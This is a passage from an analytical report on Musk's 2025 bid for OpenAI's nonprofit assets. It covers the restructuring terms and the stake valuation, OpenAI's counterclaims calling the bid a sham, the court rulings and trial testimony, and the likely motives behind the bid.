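Most of the terms the attorneys general obtained concern control. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, can remove them, and must approve any change to the PBC's mission or sale of its material assets. The nonprofit keeps these powers as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. The PBC must also give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, technology and staff without charge, which has monetary value beyond the 26 percent stake.

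The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and had come away with about a quarter of the shares. He compared the deal to a mugger demanding all your money and settling for half, though he thought the earlier plan had been much worse. The petitioners, however, estimated that the nonprofit would receive at most 2 percent of profits for the foreseeable future, which suggests that it gained by exchanging its profit interests for shares. Both could be right, because ordinary shares gave the nonprofit more if OpenAI did moderately well and less if it did spectacularly well.

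### Comparing the outcome with the bid

Most of the increase in the value of the nonprofit's stake came from OpenAI's rising value, although the dollar figures seem to support the price-floor argument. The nonprofit had expected $30 billion to $40 billion, Musk offered $97.375 billion, and the nonprofit ended up with control and a 26 percent stake worth $130 billion. At the $300 billion valuation under discussion in February, that stake would have been worth $78 billion, $19 billion less than the bid. At a $157 billion valuation, it would have been worth $41 billion, about what the press had predicted.

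Because the bid was a fixed sum in dollars, it also became easier to match as the company grew. Matching it would have taken 62 percent of the shares in October 2024 and less than 20 percent a year later. If OpenAI had instead treated the bid as equal to 32.5 percent of the company, the nonprofit's stake would have been worth about $162 billion in October 2025.

The nonprofit's percentage share is the better test of whether it got a better bargain, but the answer depends on the starting point. The Information had reported a share of at least 25 percent four months before the bid, so 26 percent was hardly an improvement. The Financial Times's figure of $30 billion was 19 percent of the company at the older valuation or 10 percent at the newer one, and the newspaper may have assumed either. Compared with that figure, the nonprofit gained either 7 percentage points, worth about $35 billion in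 October, or 16 points, worth $80 billion.

The comparison with 25 percent also slightly understates the final deal. The nonprofit would have lost control under the 2024 plan, but in October it kept control and also received a warrant. New investors had bought into OpenAI in the meantime, leaving less of it for everyone else. The nonprofit's terms therefore improved. The bid may have contributed, but so may the attorneys general, the petitioners and a year of public criticism, and the figures cannot show how much each mattered.

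### Whether regulators used the bid

The bid would have mattered most if the attorneys general used it. Delaware Attorney General Jennings retained the investment bank Moelis & Company, along with outside lawyers, to analyze the transaction. In May 2025, Zeff (2025) noted in *Delaware attorney general reportedly hires a bank to evaluate OpenAI's restructuring plan* that an independent valuation could prolong the process. Moelis would almost certainly have known about the bid, and an adviser would normally consider recent offers, but there is no public record of whether it gave this one any weight. Delaware's announcement mentions neither the bid nor any valuation by Moelis.

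The bid does not appear in California's memorandum either, and the memorandum puts no dollar value on the stake. Bonta agreed not to object, relying on information from OpenAI, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Bankers use such wording for a price within a reasonable range, which is a lower standard than what Toberoff had asked for in January, the best price an auction could produce. If the bid influenced California, it most likely did so by making OpenAI and its advisers more careful about what they presented as fair.

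### What the stake is worth now

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion on 31 December 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). This included $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The value has almost certainly risen since. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy put the Foundation's assets at roughly $200 billion during closing arguments in May 2026, when OpenAI was worth $852 billion.

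That is about twice the consortium's offer, but that offer was in cash. Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is in one company's shares, and it can spend only what it raises by selling those shares or borrowing against them. In 2025 it gave away about $41 million.

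## Whether the bid was a real attempt to buy

### OpenAI's case that it was a sham

On 9 April 2025 OpenAI filed two counterclaims against Musk and xAI in Musk's lawsuit, both about the bid. It called the bid a "sham", alleging that the buyers had publicly claimed to want the nonprofit's assets for $97.375 billion when they really wanted to disrupt a competitor. These allegations were still unproven in August 2026.

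OpenAI's best evidence that the bid was not a real attempt to buy is that the letter of intent came with no proof of financing. Buyers who wanted a board to take an offer of $97 billion in cash seriously would normally show that they had the money. The buyers said they had based their price partly on projections, but OpenAI alleged that it had never published any or given any to the investors named in the letter. It also alleged that none of those investors had studied the business, though this means little because a first approach often comes before due diligence.

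According to OpenAI, Ron Baron, whose firm was one of the seven named buyers, became flustered when CNBC asked him about the bid. OpenAI says he admitted that he had done very little work on it and had committed only $5 million, about 0.005 percent of the price. If all six investment firms had put in the same amount, they would have raised $30 million, leaving xAI and the unnamed investors to find more than $97.3 billion. Musk might have supplied most of that himself or found larger backers later. But Baron's small commitment suggests that in February the consortium was mainly Musk, along with some friends who had lent their names.

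OpenAI also alleged that Baron had described the aim as getting "discovery" and going "behind the wall" at OpenAI. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents. Baron may have meant due diligence, which any buyer would want. Either way, the remark was awkward for the consortium because the letter would have given xAI access to OpenAI's books.

OpenAI's complaint that Toberoff gave the letter to the Wall Street Journal before it reached the board is a weaker part of the case. A serious buyer facing a hostile chief executive might also go to the press, since a board finds a public offer harder to ignore.

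OpenAI also alleged that the price was a joke. Citing a Guardian column, it traced the figure to 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's novel *Look to Windward*. Musk has taken names for SpaceX craft from the same series. The bid was $97.375 billion, which matches 974 only when rounded to $97.4 billion. An offer with a joke in its price could still be sincere. Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was $54.20 a share, which many people took as a reference to cannabis, and he ended up paying it.

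To show motive, OpenAI pointed to the bid's timing and Musk's other conduct. The bid came six days after the injunction hearing, while OpenAI was raising money and talking to both attorneys general. OpenAI also alleged that in January 2025, when it announced the Stargate data-center venture with Oracle and SoftBank, Musk privately urged investors to stay out. If he did, he was willing to interfere with OpenAI's fundraising shortly before the bid. OpenAI also quoted journalists who doubted the offer, including Axios' *Musk lawyers say he'll drop bid for OpenAI* (2025), which described it as more a gambit than a serious effort to take control. Those journalists were interpreting the same public facts within days of the offer, so their agreement adds little evidence.

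### How Musk's side replied

When Toberoff announced the bid, he said that if OpenAI's leaders were set on becoming a for-profit company, it was "vital that the charity be fairly compensated" for losing control of the technology, Iron Mountain Daily News (2025) reported. By this reasoning, the offer could be sincere even if the buyers expected the board to refuse it.

In April 2025, California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit and denied him relator status, which would have let Musk sue on the state's behalf. OpenAI informed the court of this in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk's lawyers replied that the decision "mischaracterizes or misunderstands" the consortium, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

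In May they asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the counterclaims, arguing mainly that OpenAI had no right to sue over the communications at issue, whatever the buyers had intended. MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025) reported that they relied on two protections for communications with "government officials and opposing counsel". The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects people from liability for petitioning the government, even when they hope to hurt a competitor. California's litigation privilege generally prevents one side in a lawsuit from suing over what the other side said or wrote as part of it. Mealey's (2025) reported that they also called the reasoning behind OpenAI's fraud theory "circular".

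The litigation privilege had an obvious application because Musk's trial lawyer had written the letter of intent and sent it to OpenAI's trial lawyers during the case. But those facts also made the bid look less like an acquisition and more like a step in the lawsuit.

### The August 2025 ruling

OpenAI had pleaded two claims. One was for unfair competition under California law, which covers "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. OpenAI argued the bid was unfair because it was meant to weaken a competitor in a way that threatened competition in AI, contrary to the policy of the antitrust laws. It argued the bid was fraudulent because it misled the public about what the buyers wanted. For this claim, OpenAI sought restitution and an order against similar conduct in future.

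The other claim was for tortious interference with prospective economic advantage, which means wrongly disrupting business relationships that would probably have brought someone future benefits. OpenAI named its relationships with investors, employees and customers, and asked for damages, including punitive damages. This claim requires conduct that is wrongful apart from the interference itself. OpenAI relied on the alleged unfair competition for that, so if the unfair competition claim fails, the interference claim probably fails too.

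On 12 August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss either claim, and in the same order she dismissed Musk's racketeering allegations against OpenAI and Microsoft. She held that Musk's promotion of the bid in the media was too far removed from advocacy in court for the litigation privilege to cover it, according to *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2025). Swift (2025), in *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*, likewise described the surviving counterclaims as concerning the public sharing of the letter. The distinction makes sense because a lawyer must be able to write to opposing lawyers without risking a new lawsuit, but does not need to send the same letter to a newspaper to conduct the case.

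Gonzalez Rogers found OpenAI's counterclaims "sufficient" and rejected Musk's motion to dismiss them, The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims* reported. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. The ruling was therefore not a finding that Musk had harassed OpenAI, though some headlines made it sound like one. OpenAI still had to prove that the bidders did not mean what they said, and that the bid had harmed it.

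OpenAI could have difficulty proving that the bid did it much harm. It said it had spent money on advisers and staff time, which is plausible because its board commissioned legal and financial analyses. It also said the bid might raise its cost of capital, but its valuation more than tripled in the year to October 2025.

### Zuckerberg and the search for backers

Musk's text to Mark Zuckerberg, which Courthouse News reported from the trial, shows that he looked for at least one very wealthy partner. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta is among the named buyers.

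Musk's approach to Zuckerberg is some evidence that the bid was more than a publicity exercise, because Zuckerberg could have paid for a large part of it. It is little evidence against the idea that Musk wanted to obstruct OpenAI, because Meta also competes with OpenAI and Zuckerberg had his own reasons to want the restructuring to become slower or more expensive. A joint purchase by two of OpenAI's competitors would also have been hard to present as a rescue of the charity.

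### Birchall's testimony

The fullest account of the bid from Musk's side came from Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money and testified on 30 April 2026, shortly after Musk. According to The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman*, Birchall's testimony was nearly over when somebody passed a note to the lawyer questioning him, who then asked whether he was familiar with xAI's bid for OpenAI's assets.

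Birchall recalled that a lawyer working with Musk's side had asked California's attorney general to make sure the nonprofit's assets were properly valued. Birchall understood that Altman was negotiating for both the charity and the company, and trying to get the assets at a discount. The offer was meant to create "a market bid that would need to be considered by the attorney general".

OpenAI's lawyers objected, and the judge struck the answer for lack of foundation, meaning that Birchall had not shown how he knew this. Musk's lawyer then covered the subject again in smaller steps, and Birchall repeated that Altman "was on both sides of the table". On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer Bradley Wilson asked how much of Birchall's knowledge came from people other than lawyers. Birchall said he would have a hard time separating it. Wilson then moved to strike everything Birchall had said about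 the bid.

Gonzalez Rogers sent the jury home early and questioned Birchall herself. He said he did not remember discussing the bid with Musk or with Shivon Zilis, a Musk associate and former OpenAI director. He had called potential investors with whom Musk and his circle had long relationships to see if they were interested, then passed them to the lawyers. The only number discussed in those calls was the total price, which he said he got from the legal team, not from Musk. He did not remember who had chosen it and could not recall anyone but Toberoff working on the analysis behind it. As far as he knew, nobody in the group had internal OpenAI documents.

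The judge said she was struggling to understand how he could have helped raise that much money and remember so little. "You must have been very convincing," she told him. "You're not very convincing today." She asked whether a lawyer had told him that the bid was part of the litigation. He said no, it was strictly a business deal.

That answer created a problem for Musk's lawyers. At a deposition before the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo had repeatedly objected to OpenAI's questions about the bid on the grounds that the communications were privileged. OpenAI had obtained no discovery on the subject. Confidential legal advice about a business deal can be privileged, but the deal itself is not, and Musk's side had now raised it in front of the jury. Toberoff eventually admitted that he was behind the note. "Sounds like you wanted to open the door, then," Gonzalez Rogers said. *OpenAI Judge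 Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) traced the opening to an earlier mistake by Musk's lawyers, who failed to object to a document during his cross-examination.

The judge ended the day without ruling on Wilson's motion. Bret Taylor later testified about the bid on 12 May.

Birchall made the calls, so his account is useful evidence of how the bid came together, but it is weaker evidence of what Musk wanted. He could not say that he had discussed the purpose with Musk, and he could not separate what he knew from what lawyers had told him. His explanation matches Toberoff's January 2025 letter to the attorneys general, so nobody invented it for the trial. But the letter and the testimony are not independent sources, because Toberoff wrote both the letter and the offer, apparently supplied the price, and prompted the question in court.

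### What the verdict decided

Fortune (2026) reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two of the 26 claims from his November 2024 complaint. He was seeking as much as $134 billion, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. The jury was only advisory, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*, and the judge kept the main financial questions for herself.

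On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed the claims, AP reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust, or any question about the bid. Musk made the bid six months after filing the federal case, so it could not have affected whether he sued in time.

MLex reported after the verdict that Musk's lawyers had begun preparing an appeal and a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims, which the judge had put on hold in April 2025. The judge remarked that the trial had shown "a lot of competition" in the AI industry. That was a bad sign for Musk's antitrust claims, but it does not help OpenAI either, since part of OpenAI's unfair-competition theory is that the bid threatened competition.

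The counterclaims were still unresolved after the trial. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026), published on 1 July, reported that Gonzalez Rogers had appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims, the counterclaims and everything else without a final judgment. In August Musk responded to each of OpenAI's 127 allegations, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026). He also pleaded "unclean hands", the defense that a court should not help a party that has itself behaved unfairly. If the mediation produces a settlement, a court may never decide whether the bid was a sham.

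### A purchase, a price or an obstruction

The best reason to think Musk would have bought OpenAI is that he had wanted control of it for years. OpenAI alleged that during the 2017 dispute over a for-profit company, he had Birchall register a corporation for the purpose, called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. In 2025 he owned an AI company that could have absorbed OpenAI's business. If the directors had agreed to sell at $97 billion, he would probably have tried hard to find the money.

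It is much less likely that Musk expected OpenAI's board to agree. Steve Jang, an investor at Kindred Ventures, told Fortune (2025) the day after the bid that Musk probably didn't expect this, but that the offer would force a review and a vote and show the market what the buyers thought OpenAI was worth. The thin preparation fits this view. The promise, two days after the offer, to withdraw it if OpenAI stopped the conversion also fits, because someone whose main aim was to own OpenAI would have had little reason to make it.

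Of the possible motives, setting a price for the nonprofit has the most direct support. Toberoff asked for competitive bidding in January and explained the bid in February as a way to get the charity fair compensation, and Birchall described the same purpose under oath. The Verge's reporter wondered why a low price for the nonprofit would be a problem for Musk or xAI. One answer is that Musk had given the charity tens of millions of dollars and cared what became of it. His request that any damages go to the charity is consistent with that. Another is that a larger stake for the nonprofit would make the restructuring harder for OpenAI, xAI's competitor, to complete.

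The bid could have been meant both to raise the price and to obstruct OpenAI, and it could also have got Musk the company in the unlikely event that the board said yes. Most likely, he and Toberoff wanted to make the restructuring more expensive or stop it, and would have been glad to buy OpenAI if the chance arose.

Even if the bidders knew their offer would inconvenience OpenAI, the bid was not necessarily a sham in OpenAI's sense. To prove its fraud theory, OpenAI must show that the buyers did not intend to acquire the assets at the price they announced, and the evidence for that is mostly circumstantial. Musk and Toberoff are best placed to settle the point. Documents about how they chose the price and planned to pay it would be stronger evidence than either side's public statements.
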